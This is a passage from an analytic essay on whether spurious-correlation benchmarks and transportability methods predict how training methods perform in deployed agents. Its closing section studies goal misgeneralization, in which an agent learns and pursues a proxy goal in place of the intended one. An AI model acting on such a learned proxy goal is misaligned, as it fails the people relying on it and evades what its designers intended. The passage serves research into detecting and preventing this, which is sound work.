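The method and the correlation both influence reliance, and reliance influences failure. The S-node is there because benchmark builders choose the strength of the correlation, whereas in an agent's training data it is whatever it happens to be. Developers may also choose a method because they suspect a strong correlation, which would add an arrow from *Z* to *X*. A comparison of existing agents could then mislead in the same way as the clinic's records. Benchmark studies don't have this arrow because researchers run every method on the same data.

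In this diagram, the only path from the S-node to failure goes through *Z*. The strength of the correlation is therefore S-admissible, and the reweighting formula applies. Subtracting the failure rate under a new method from the rate under ordinary training gives the same formula for the reduction in failures:

$$\text{reduction in the target} = \sum_z \Delta_x(z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here Δₓ(*z*) is the reduction that method *x* achieves in the benchmark when the correlation has strength *z*.

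### An invented example in which the ranking reverses

The figures in this example are invented. Method A reduces failures by 20 percentage points where the correlation is strong and by 2 points where it is weak. Method B reduces them by 8 and 6 points, respectively. The correlation is strong in 90% of the benchmark's training runs but in only 10% of the runs that produce deployed agents.

| | Method A | Method B |
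|---|---|---|
| Reduction where the correlation is strong | 20 | 8 |
| Reduction where it is weak | 2 | 6 |
| Average in the benchmark (90% strong) | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 = **18.2** | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = **7.8** |
| Average in deployment (10% strong) | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = **3.8** | 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 6 = **6.2** |

Method A clearly beats method B on the benchmark but loses to it in deployment. Each method works the same way in both settings and still reduces failures in deployment, so the ranking changes only because the mix of cases does. The two methods tie when the correlation is strong in 25% of runs, so a developer choosing between them only needs to know whether the true share is above or below 25%.

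Such reversals also occur in real experiments. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the digit. They compared ordinary training with Learning from Failure, which trains a second network to pick up the colour shortcut and then gives more weight to the images that this network gets wrong. When the correlation was strong and affected most images, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on images whose colour suggests the wrong digit from 48.5% to 65.6%. When the correlation was weak and affected few images, it lowered accuracy on such images from 91.1% to 68.4%.

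Kuang and colleagues attribute the loss to the second network, which also learns to recognize digits if few images carry a misleading colour. The method then gives little weight to the ordinary images this network gets right, which the main classifier needs most. If a developer's datasets were all of one type or the other, then by the reweighting formula the method would raise average accuracy only if more than about 57% of them had the strong correlation.

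Kuang and colleagues also compared how common misleading features were in benchmarks and in data not designed to mislead. By their measure, every benchmark example had such features, compared with only 8% of a large collection of internet photographs and 15% of a dataset on criminal reoffending. A benchmark's mix of cases can therefore be far from the mix found elsewhere. These are datasets for classifiers, though, so we can't infer from them how strong the correlations in an agent's training data are.

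### When nobody can measure the correlation in deployment

Using the formula requires P\*(*z*), the distribution of correlation strengths in the training runs behind deployed agents. To estimate it, an agent's developer would first have to find out which features are spurious. In the invented example, a developer who didn't know the share of strong cases could conclude only that method A reduces failures by between 2 and 20 points and method B by between 6 and 8.

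Using a proxy instead can go wrong, as the language-skill example shows. Suppose that in both settings a scanning tool flags 90% of datasets with a strong correlation and wrongly flags 10% of those with a weak one. In the benchmark, nearly 99% of flagged datasets have a strong correlation, because most datasets do. In deployment, only half of them do, because strong correlations are rarer there.

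A developer who used the flag in place of *Z* in the formula would take the benchmark's average effects for flagged and unflagged datasets and weight them by how often the tool flags datasets in deployment. They would predict a reduction of 12.6 points for method A and 7.2 for method B. The correct figures are 3.8 and 6.2, so they would choose the wrong method. A developer who knows the tool's error rates can avoid this mistake by calculating the true share from the flagged share. The tool would flag 18% of deployment datasets, which is possible only if the true share is 10%.

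### When some correlation strengths never occur in the benchmark

The formula also needs an effect for every value of *z* that occurs in the target, a requirement statisticians call positivity, or overlap. For clinical trials, *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) states that a person with any combination of characteristics found in the target must have had some chance of being in the trial. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) notes that the reverse is not required. A trial may include kinds of people who are absent from the target, since they receive no weight.

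Confound benchmarks can easily fail this requirement. In Waterbirds, for example, every standard training run has the same correlation strength. If the invented benchmark had contained only strong cases, it would have measured reductions of 20 points for method A and 8 for method B, but not the effect of either method in weak cases. The 10% of deployment runs with a strong correlation would contribute 2 points to method A's total and 0.8 to method B's. The contribution of the other 90% would remain unknown even if the benchmark were repeated thousands of times.

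*Transportability without positivity* (2023) describes two common responses. Researchers can restrict the conclusion to the part of the target that the study covers, but then they no longer answer the original question. Or they can leave the variable that lacks overlap out of the adjustment, which is safe only if omitting it causes little bias. In the invented example, omitting correlation strength would cause the error that the formula was meant to correct. The paper instead proposes using statistical estimates where the data overlap and a simulation model elsewhere. For training methods, such a simulation would require a theory of how each method behaves at untested correlation strengths.

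*Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) defines the transportable population as the part of the target population whose relevant characteristics had some chance of appearing in the experiment. If a job-training study enrolled only highly motivated people, its results do not extend to unmotivated people, even if nobody measured motivation.

According to *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019), a trial on mild hypertension and another on severe hypertension can together cover a target population that includes both, though neither does alone. The effect in each trial must equal the effect in the matching part of the target. By the same reasoning, a set of benchmarks with correlations ranging from weak to strong could cover deployments that no single benchmark covers, as long as correlation strength is the only difference that matters among the benchmarks and between them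 and deployment.

### When an S-node points to the outcome

The minimal diagram assumes that the same degree of reliance produces failures equally often in the benchmark and in deployment. That is hard to believe when failure means a wrong label in one setting and a harmful action in the other. Without this assumption, the diagram needs another S-node, with an arrow to *Y*. Because this arrow is direct, correlation strength no longer separates the S-nodes from the outcome, and no other variable does either. The reductions of 20, 2, 8 and 6 points could all be different in deployment.

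If developers can observe how often agents trained with each method fail in deployment, the target setting, and no hidden factor influences both the choice of method and the failures, those observations give the effect directly and the benchmark is unnecessary. If there is such a hidden factor, for example because cautious companies choose particular methods and also supervise their agents more closely, the problem has the same structure as the drug example that no formula can solve.

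A more useful possibility is to divide the work between benchmark and deployment. If a method affects failures only by changing reliance, and no hidden factor influences both reliance and failures, Pearl and Bareinboim's results permit this formula:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_r P^*(y \mid r) \sum_z P(r \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The benchmark shows how each method changes reliance, and observations of deployed agents show how often a given degree of reliance leads to failure. The effect can then be transported despite the S-node at the outcome, but only if researchers measure reliance in deployed agents and measure the same quantity as the benchmark did.

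Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains how this last condition can fail. Two sound studies can appear to connect because both use a phrase like "legal reasoning", even though they measured different things in different systems. Evidence for each step is then not evidence for the whole chain. If "reliance" means a drop in accuracy on bird photographs in one study and a tendency to pursue a proxy goal in the other, the two results cannot be combined in the formula. Reynolds also argues that causal claims about a target should meet the requirements of transportability theory, and that general evidence of robustness is not enough.

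For language models, *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a similar condition. If a model's behaviour depends only on the features of a situation that affect the payoff, a certain kind of error measured on a test suite will have the same expected value in any setting with the same mix of those features. If the model also responds to details that don't affect the payoff, such as framing, the error may be small in the tests but large in a deployment with identical payoffs.

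### The knowledge that a diagram requires

One objection is that drawing the diagram requires knowledge that researchers lack. An analyst who leaves out an S-node must already believe that a mechanism works the same way in a deployed agent as in a benchmark model. This is a version of the extrapolator's circle. Deaton and Cartwright argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that a trial's estimates apply only to its own sample and that extending them to any other group requires justification. An analyst can record that justification in a diagram but must get it from elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that selection diagrams require more knowledge than ordinary causal graphs.

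They reply that anyone who transfers a finding relies on such knowledge, whether or not they write it down. A diagram makes the assumptions explicit, so critics can dispute a particular missing arrow and work out how the conclusion changes if they are right. The knowledge can also be qualitative, since an analyst has to say where the settings may differ but not by how much, and can add an S-node wherever there is doubt. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, welcomed Deaton and Cartwright's position on the status of trials but was puzzled by how they described the alternatives.

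The reply defends the method persuasively, but it does not help someone who has no reason to leave out any S-node. They learn only that the benchmark result cannot be transported as things stand, which is still useful because the diagram shows which mechanism to investigate next. According to the review *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations*, Cinelli and Pearl showed in 2021 that an effect can sometimes be estimated even when only some of the mechanisms match. Their method adds assumptions about how the remaining causes combine, and they applied it to trials of vitamin A and child mortality in Indonesia and Nepal.

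### Bounds when the exact effect is out of reach

When the data and the diagram do not determine an effect exactly, they may still limit it to a range. In *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025), Park and Lee call a probability partially transportable if the data and diagram narrow it to less than the full interval from 0 to 1. They use such bounds to rule out an action without trying it when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another action.

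In the invented example, suppose the developer knows only that at most 20% of deployment runs have a strong correlation. Method A then reduces failures by 2 to 5.6 points, and method B by 6 to 6.4. The developer can choose method B without knowing the exact share.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, show how to calculate the worst case for a classifier. They search all the models that reproduce the source data and fit the selection diagram for the one in which the classifier makes the most errors. The search is manageable when the variables are simple. For example, if a cause and its effect each have two possible values, there are only four functions from one to the other, and the task is to find the worst permitted probabilities for those functions. For images, they use neural networks to represent the candidate models.

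In one of their simulations, a classifier that relied on an unstable feature had error rates of 1% and 4% in two source settings and 49% in a target. In the worst target consistent with the diagram, its error rate would have been about 90%. Another classifier had similar error rates in the sources, 3% and 5%, but it used a feature whose mechanism was the same in every setting. Its error rate was 4% in the target and would have been about 5% in the worst case. Researchers could have identified the safe classifier from the diagram, but not from source accuracy.

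Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested group DRO, the method that did well on Waterbirds. They used a version of Colored MNIST in which the task was to tell high digits from low ones. Colour matched the correct label in 90% of cases in one source and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed this correlation to have any strength in the target, or even to be reversed. The worst-case error rate was about 95% for ordinary training and 90% for group DRO, compared with 50% for random guessing. Invariant risk minimization, a method for finding relationships that hold in every source, reached 65%. A classifier given only greyscale images had a worst-case error rate of 25%, the lowest possible.

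The researchers' own training procedure also reached 25%, but it relied on the selection diagram, which the other methods cannot use. The bounds cover only targets in which the link between colour and label may change and everything else stays the same. Collecting more images from the two sources would not narrow the bounds, because the uncertainty comes from what the diagram does not specify about the target.

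## Whether confound benchmarks measure reliance on shortcuts

Under Premise 1, a method that raises a benchmark score also makes the model rely less on the spurious feature. Whether this is true depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its builders say it measures. Researchers have no agreed measure of reliance to check the scores against, so they have mostly compared benchmarks with one another. Benchmarks that all measure how well a training method suppresses shortcuts should rank the methods in roughly the same order.

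### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the ranking of training methods often changes from one benchmark to the next. They compared worst-group accuracies that Yuzhe Yang and colleagues had published for 22 methods in 2023. Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with those on CelebA, a collection of portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature. They correlated negatively with scores on NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of object, plant and animal in settings such as grass, water and dim light. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on data in which every group is equally common, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

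The methods averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, and their scores varied by similar amounts, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. The cause was therefore not that every method scored too close to the maximum for the rankings to be informative.

The reversal for DFR is less well supported than the general finding. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, following the same procedure, another method, LISA, came first on Waterbirds. Since the winner changed between two runs of the same benchmark, some of the disagreement between benchmarks may be noise. But the published scores for WILDS, another group of datasets, showed similar disagreements.

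### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements for benchmarks used to choose a method. Ordinary training must do noticeably worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is no failure to repair. Different methods must receive different scores. The benchmark must also have convergent validity, meaning that its results resemble those of benchmarks that measure the same thing and differ from those of benchmarks that measure something else.

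They applied these requirements to eight established benchmarks and two new ones they built as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, so it should behave like the original. Animals vs. Plants contains photographs from Asia and Europe, and the continent is too hard to recognize from a picture for a network to use it as a shortcut.

One established benchmark, ImageNetBG, failed all three requirements. The background is meant to be a misleading cue for nine broad object classes, but the commonly used version has no background labels, so methods that need group labels use the classes as groups. After ordinary training, accuracy varied so little across these groups that there was no real worst group for a method to improve. The standard deviation was 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds.

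To test the third requirement, Bell and colleagues had to decide which benchmarks measure the same thing. Researchers often describe a spurious correlation by the mutual information between the feature and the label, which depends on how often the two occur together. It doesn't measure whether a network can use the feature. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise but kept the original background labels, the mutual information would stay the same, even though the network would have no shortcut to learn.

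### K, a measure of how much the shortcut matters

Their alternative statistic, K, depends on the network as well as the data. It requires training the same network twice. The first version, M_ERM, gets ordinary training. The second, M_RW, gives each training example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so a rule that fails on a small group becomes costly. K compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to the correct answers in the worst test group:

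$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{WG}_{test} \mid X^{WG}_{test}, M_{RW})}{P(Y^{WG}_{test} \mid X^{WG}_{test}, M_{ERM})}$$

K is zero if both versions do equally well on that group, and large if the network does much better once training penalizes the shortcut. Bell and colleagues tested K by altering Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the correlation between bird and background, and when they added noise to the birds, which made the background relatively more useful. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

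They then measured how closely each benchmark's results matched those of the others. A valid benchmark should agree most with benchmarks of similar K, and agreement should decline as the difference in K grows. They use the steepness of that decline to measure convergent validity, so a higher number is better.

| Benchmark | Label and spurious feature | K | Spread across groups after ordinary training | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
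|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird; background | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | hair colour; gender | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | finding on a chest X-ray; race and gender | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | toxic comment; group it mentions | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
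| ImageNetBG | object; background (unlabelled) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | relation between sentences; negation words | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. MultiNLI meets the first two requirements but not the third. Bell and colleagues attribute this to how researchers adopted the dataset, which was built for a different purpose.

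NICO++ has a K of −0.47, the lowest of all. The reweighted network did worse on its worst group than the ordinary network did, so the shortcut is probably not what makes NICO++ hard. *NICO++* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, supports this. It compared nine datasets and found that NICO++ had the most covariate shift, where the images look different in a new setting, and the least concept shift, where the relation between image and label changes. Suppressing shortcuts helps mainly with concept shift, so a method designed to do that can help little on NICO++. This may be why a good result on Waterbirds did not predict a good result on NICO++.

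K might measure how badly a network learns rare groups, whatever the reason, rather than its reliance on shortcuts, since the reweighted version gives those groups more weight. The noise experiment counts against this, because K fell while the groups in Waterbirds stayed the same size. A second worry is that Waterbirds and Citybirds share the top score of 0.41 partly because each has a near copy in the comparison, with exactly the same K. The two are supposed to agree, and their agreement probably makes both declines steeper. The ordering in the table is therefore better evidence against the benchmarks at the bottom than for those at the top.

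Language-model benchmarks can fail the same kind of test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 of them ranked models. Benchmarks of the same capability gave consistently similar rankings. Among benchmarks of refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection, the correlation between two with the same label was often close to zero or negative.

### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

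To choose a method for a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating the dataset's K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared the chosen method with group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with ReSample, which had the best average over the valid ones. ReSample draws training examples from small groups more often.

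The method from the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++, but the gains were small. Dollar Street, the most realistic case in the study, is a collection of household photographs from different regions of the world. Worst-group accuracy there was 58.65% with group DRO and 59.25% with the method from the closest benchmark. The study used three random seeds, and the choice of seeds could easily account for a 0.6-point improvement.

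Averaged over all eight datasets, group DRO scored 71.5%, the method that won on the closest benchmark scored 71.8%, and ReSample scored 72.3%. Choosing ReSample by averaging only the valid benchmarks thus worked slightly better than matching each dataset to its closest benchmark. Matching lost the most on MetaShift, where the closest valid benchmark was Colored MNIST. The method that won on Colored MNIST's digits scored 72.3% on MetaShift's photographs of cats and dogs, compared with 80.0% for ReSample.

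Some of the differences between methods may rest on very few images. The three NICO++ scores in the study, 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, equal 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. Scores like these would result if each were averaged over three training runs and the worst group had 15 test images. In that case, each method would differ from the next by one correct answer across the three runs.

Bell and colleagues also question whether Dollar Street is the right kind of problem for these methods. Its K is low, so networks may do badly on photographs from some regions for reasons other than a shortcut. If so, a better defence against shortcuts would leave most of those errors uncorrected.

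Group DRO, ReSample and two related methods had high median accuracy and varied little from one benchmark to another. All four give more weight to rare groups or classes in some way. A developer can be fairly confident that this general approach will help on another dataset with a known shortcut, but much less confident about which version will perform best.

### Accuracy on the line

In a confound benchmark, researchers plant the shortcut. They also test classifiers on datasets where the setting changes naturally, such as X-rays from another hospital or wildlife photographs from another camera. On many of these datasets, shortcuts seemed to do no harm. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training algorithms on seven such datasets and found that ordinary training, when carefully tuned, did as well as any method designed for new settings.

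Other researchers found that models with higher accuracy in the training setting also had higher accuracy in the new one. They call this pattern accuracy on the line, because the models lie close to a straight line on a graph of one accuracy against the other. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, give the definition as follows. There must be a number *a* and a small tolerance ε such that every model *f* satisfies

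$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}(f))\right| \le \epsilon$$

The subscripts stand for "in-distribution", meaning new examples from the training setting, and "out-of-distribution", meaning examples from the changed setting. The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. For instance, it converts an accuracy of 50% to 0 and 84% to about 1. If *a* is positive, models that are more accurate in the training setting are also more accurate in the changed setting.

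If models relied on spurious features, one would expect some to gain accuracy on the training distribution and lose it elsewhere. Many researchers therefore took accuracy on the line, where models that do better on the training distribution also do better on others, as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute the pattern to the datasets, arguing that their spurious correlations do not change enough to hurt models that rely on them.

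A test set penalizes reliance on a spurious feature only if the feature's correlation with the label weakens enough. Suppose the intended feature gives the right label 80% of the time in every setting, and a spurious feature gives it 90% of the time in training. If the spurious feature is still right 85% of the time in the test set, a model that follows it is more accurate in both settings, and the models show accuracy on the line. The test set then rewards reliance on the spurious feature even though the correlation has weakened. The shortcut becomes less accurate than the intended feature only when the spurious feature is right less than 80% of the time.

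*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper from the same line of work, states more generally that a dataset is a reliable test if the spurious correlation reverses in the new setting or the spurious feature becomes a noisy enough guide to the label. A simulation in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) gave a matching result. A model using every feature predicted better than one using only the causal feature while the other features kept their relation to the outcome, but worse once that relation changed sign.

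Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues gave conditions under which a benchmark tests reliance on spurious features. They proved that accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models' accuracy on familiar data predicts their accuracy on shifted data, disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS, the two leading benchmark collections, still showed the pattern. They conclude that those datasets are misspecified for this purpose, and recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break a spurious correlation.

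The abstract calls the conditions necessary and sufficient, but the announcement of Salaudeen's lecture in MIT's *Autonomy Tea Talk* series calls them sufficient and "in some cases necessary". If they are only sufficient, the audit establishes less, since a dataset that violates them might still reveal reliance on shortcuts in some other way. The safer conclusion is that accuracy on the line does not show that models avoid shortcuts, because it can occur whether or not they rely on them.

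Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case where trusting good test results would have been dangerous. Researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs in chest images, but many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well at any hospital that takes the images after treatment, but it misses untreated patients, the people a diagnostic tool is meant to identify.

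This criticism applies less to confound benchmarks such as Waterbirds, whose builders deliberately reversed the correlation in the groups where models usually do worst. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points while average accuracy fell. The natural explanation is that the model relied less on the background, since a general improvement in recognizing birds could account for the gain but doesn't fit the fall in average accuracy. Premise 1 therefore holds up well on this narrow point.

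### Failures that an average hides

Even a dataset with accuracy on the line can contain many images on which better models do worse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) had already reported such inverse patterns in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, and in four of five other datasets. An earlier large study had found none.

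Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to search for these images. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and record which images from the new setting each model labels correctly. The search then looks for a selection **s** of a fixed number *S* of images on which accuracy in the training setting predicts accuracy as negatively as possible:

$$\min_{\mathbf{s}}\ \text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{ID},\ \text{acc}^{\mathbf{s}}_{OOD}\right) \quad \text{with } S \text{ images in } \mathbf{s}$$

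They used some of the models for the search and others to measure the final correlation. The next table shows, for each dataset, the largest selection with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Images or comments from the new setting | Largest inverse selection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
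| VLCS (objects from four photograph collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all images but −0.60 over the selected 55,000. A hospital that picked the model that was most accurate in training would therefore have picked a relatively poor one for most of these patients.

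A search for images that produce a negative correlation will tend to find some, so the comparisons matter more than the figures. Random selections of the same size still gave a strong positive correlation. The images that models got wrong most often gave a correlation near zero, which suggests that difficult or mislabelled images are not the explanation. The negative correlation also persisted, though at a different strength, when the search used one family of network designs and the final measurement used another. These checks show that the pattern extends to new models, but not that it extends to new patients, because the final measurement used the same X-rays as the search.

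OODSelect also doesn't identify the shortcut. In the chest X-rays, 68% of patients in the selected images had one category of condition around the lungs, compared with 61% overall. Most of the other datasets had no such records. The researchers asked AI models to describe what the selected images had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent. This is a disadvantage compared with Waterbirds, whose builders know which feature is spurious. With a natural dataset, researchers can find that models rely on something unstable without knowing how to measure that reliance.

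### Synthetic corruptions and natural changes

Two studies appear to contradict each other on whether a model's results on synthetic changes to images, such as added noise or artificial snow, predict its results on changes that occur naturally. Both test whether success on an artificial problem carries over to a real one, though neither is about planted correlations.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, in 213 conditions. They tested natural changes with unmodified images, including a later recreation of the ImageNet test set, objects photographed in unusual scenes, and neighbouring frames from videos. They found that robustness to synthetic changes often gave little or no robustness to natural ones.

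They measured robustness in a way that separates it from general ability. In their illustration, one model drops from 80% to 75% when the images change and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore used models without special robustness training to estimate β, the accuracy on changed images that one would expect from a given accuracy on standard ones. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

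$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard images and acc₂ is accuracy on the changed ones. On the recreated ImageNet test set, standard accuracy predicted the new accuracy almost perfectly, and most robustness techniques added nothing to the prediction. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, though the gains were only about one or two points and some models with far more data gained nothing.

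Models trained on images with tiny changes chosen to fool them were another partial exception. They had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but they were also less accurate to begin with. For networks of one common design, accuracy on the changed frames was 8.5 points lower with this training than without it.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion for driving scenes. They studied semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models had trained on the same ordinary street scenes. The researchers tested them on those scenes with 15 synthetic corruptions, and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. Average performance on the synthetic corruptions correlated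 at 0.759 with performance on the real photographs. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeated the comparison in a larger benchmark and also found a strong correlation. Both papers conclude that researchers can use synthetic corruptions instead of collecting images in bad conditions.

The results for individual conditions are more mixed. The correlation between performance in synthetic and real snow was 0.867, but for fog it was only 0.349. Changing an image's brightness predicted performance at night poorly, with a correlation of 0.270. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. Resemblance to the real condition is evidently an unreliable guide to how well a synthetic one predicts performance.

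Much of the disagreement between the two studies could come from how they measured success. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores. A model that is better at segmenting streets in general will tend to do better on both kinds of corrupted image, even if its resistance to synthetic corruption is unrelated to its resistance to real weather. Suppose that a model's score on synthetic corruptions is *c* + *u* and its score in real weather is *c* + *v*, where *c* is its general ability and *u* and *v* are independent deviations with the same variance. The correlation between the scores is then

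$$\text{corr}(c+u,\ c+v) = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

If general ability has twice the standard deviation of the other terms, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8, even though no robustness has transferred. An analyst who used Taori and colleagues' measure of effective robustness would find no transfer. The segmentation result, a correlation of 0.759, could have arisen in the same way, though this example doesn't prove that it did.

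The two results are also useful for different decisions. Someone choosing among finished models for a car that will drive in snow wants the one with the best raw score, and a synthetic test can help find it. But judging whether a training method makes models robust requires knowing what the method added. The transfer argument is about training methods, so the less encouraging study is more relevant to it.

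The two studies also looked at different kinds of change. Agnihotri and colleagues compared artificial bad weather with real bad weather on similar streets. Taori and colleagues studied natural changes, few of which had a synthetic counterpart, because adding blur or noise to photographs cannot reproduce the effect of collecting them differently.

A later study, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), suggests that what changes in the data matters more than whether the change is synthetic. It tested ten techniques for predicting a model's accuracy on unlabelled images from a new setting, and counted a technique as effective when its predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the true results. Nine of the ten were effective on two popular sets of synthetic corruptions, and most were ineffective on many natural datasets. But only two were effective on a third synthetic set, while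 nine were effective on NICO++, which consists of real photographs. Yu and colleagues suggest that prediction was easy on NICO++ because the images changed but their relation to the labels mostly did not.

### When one classifier benchmark predicts another

*OoD-Bench* (2022) draws a similar distinction between diversity shift, in which a new setting brings features that were absent from training, and correlation shift, in which a familiar feature's relation to the label changes. Waterbirds and Colored MNIST are cases of correlation shift, so a method's success on them gives little reason to expect it to succeed under diversity shift.

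Benchmarks with the same kind of shift can require different remedies. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows mathematically that ordinary training can lead a model to rely on a spurious feature in two separate ways, even in very simple tasks. One depends on the geometry of the data, because fitting the exceptions without the shortcut takes a more complicated rule. The other depends on how common the exceptions are, because training picks up a usually correct feature early and is slow to correct the reliance on it. A method that fixes one of these problems may not fix the other. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports that existing algorithms lose further accuracy when several features shift at once, which is common in real data and rare in confound benchmarks.

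Results carry over between similar benchmarks. Citybirds and Waterbirds use the same birds and the same strength of correlation, and the winner on Citybirds scored 86.7% on Waterbirds, 0.3 points below the best method there. Despite these similarities, group DRO would have been a better choice for Citybirds than the Waterbirds winner, which scored 88.5% on Citybirds, 2 points below the best.

For classifiers, then, a good result on one confound benchmark is reasonable evidence that a method will help on another with the same kind of shift and a shortcut that matters about as much. It is weak evidence of which method will be best there, and almost no evidence of how well a method will work on datasets that are difficult for other reasons.

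## Whether learning a shortcut is the same as learning a wrong goal

Premise 2 says that agents learn wrong goals through the same kind of learning failure that leads classifiers to learn shortcuts. If so, a method that acts on the cause of shortcuts should also make wrong goals less likely. Researchers have mostly studied how wrong goals arise by using small games, where they can control exactly what an agent encounters in training.

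### What the two failures share

Learning a shortcut and learning a wrong goal both begin with training data that fit more than one rule. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity when the rules are goals. Shah and colleagues say that, for any learner, the rule that training produces depends partly on chance and partly on the learner's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favour some rules over others that fit equally well.

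Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons why an agent might learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one. The proxy may involve simpler features, as a lake may be easier for a network to recognize than a species of bird. The agent may also achieve the proxy more often, and so have more experience of it to learn from. This second reason has no close counterpart in ordinary classification, where every training image comes with a label.

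### What a goal adds

A classifier gives one answer per image, whereas an agent takes a sequence of actions, each of which affects what it observes next. An agent pursuing a goal should reach the same kind of outcome from different starting points and find its way around obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues formalized this by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. Either the agent is heading for some goal *R*, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule *d* without aiming at anything. Averaging over the possible goals and the possible rules gives two probabilities for the path:

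$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here η is the probability of each goal or rule before anyone has seen the path. Under their definition, an agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the first probability is higher on average than the second.

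They tried this on scripted paths across a 20-by-20 grid. One script took the shortest route from a random start to the place where the goal had been in training. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced this path. Another script contained a single memorized route, so from a random start it wandered until it crossed that route. The calculation gave that path a probability of 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that the definition leaves open what counts as low reward.

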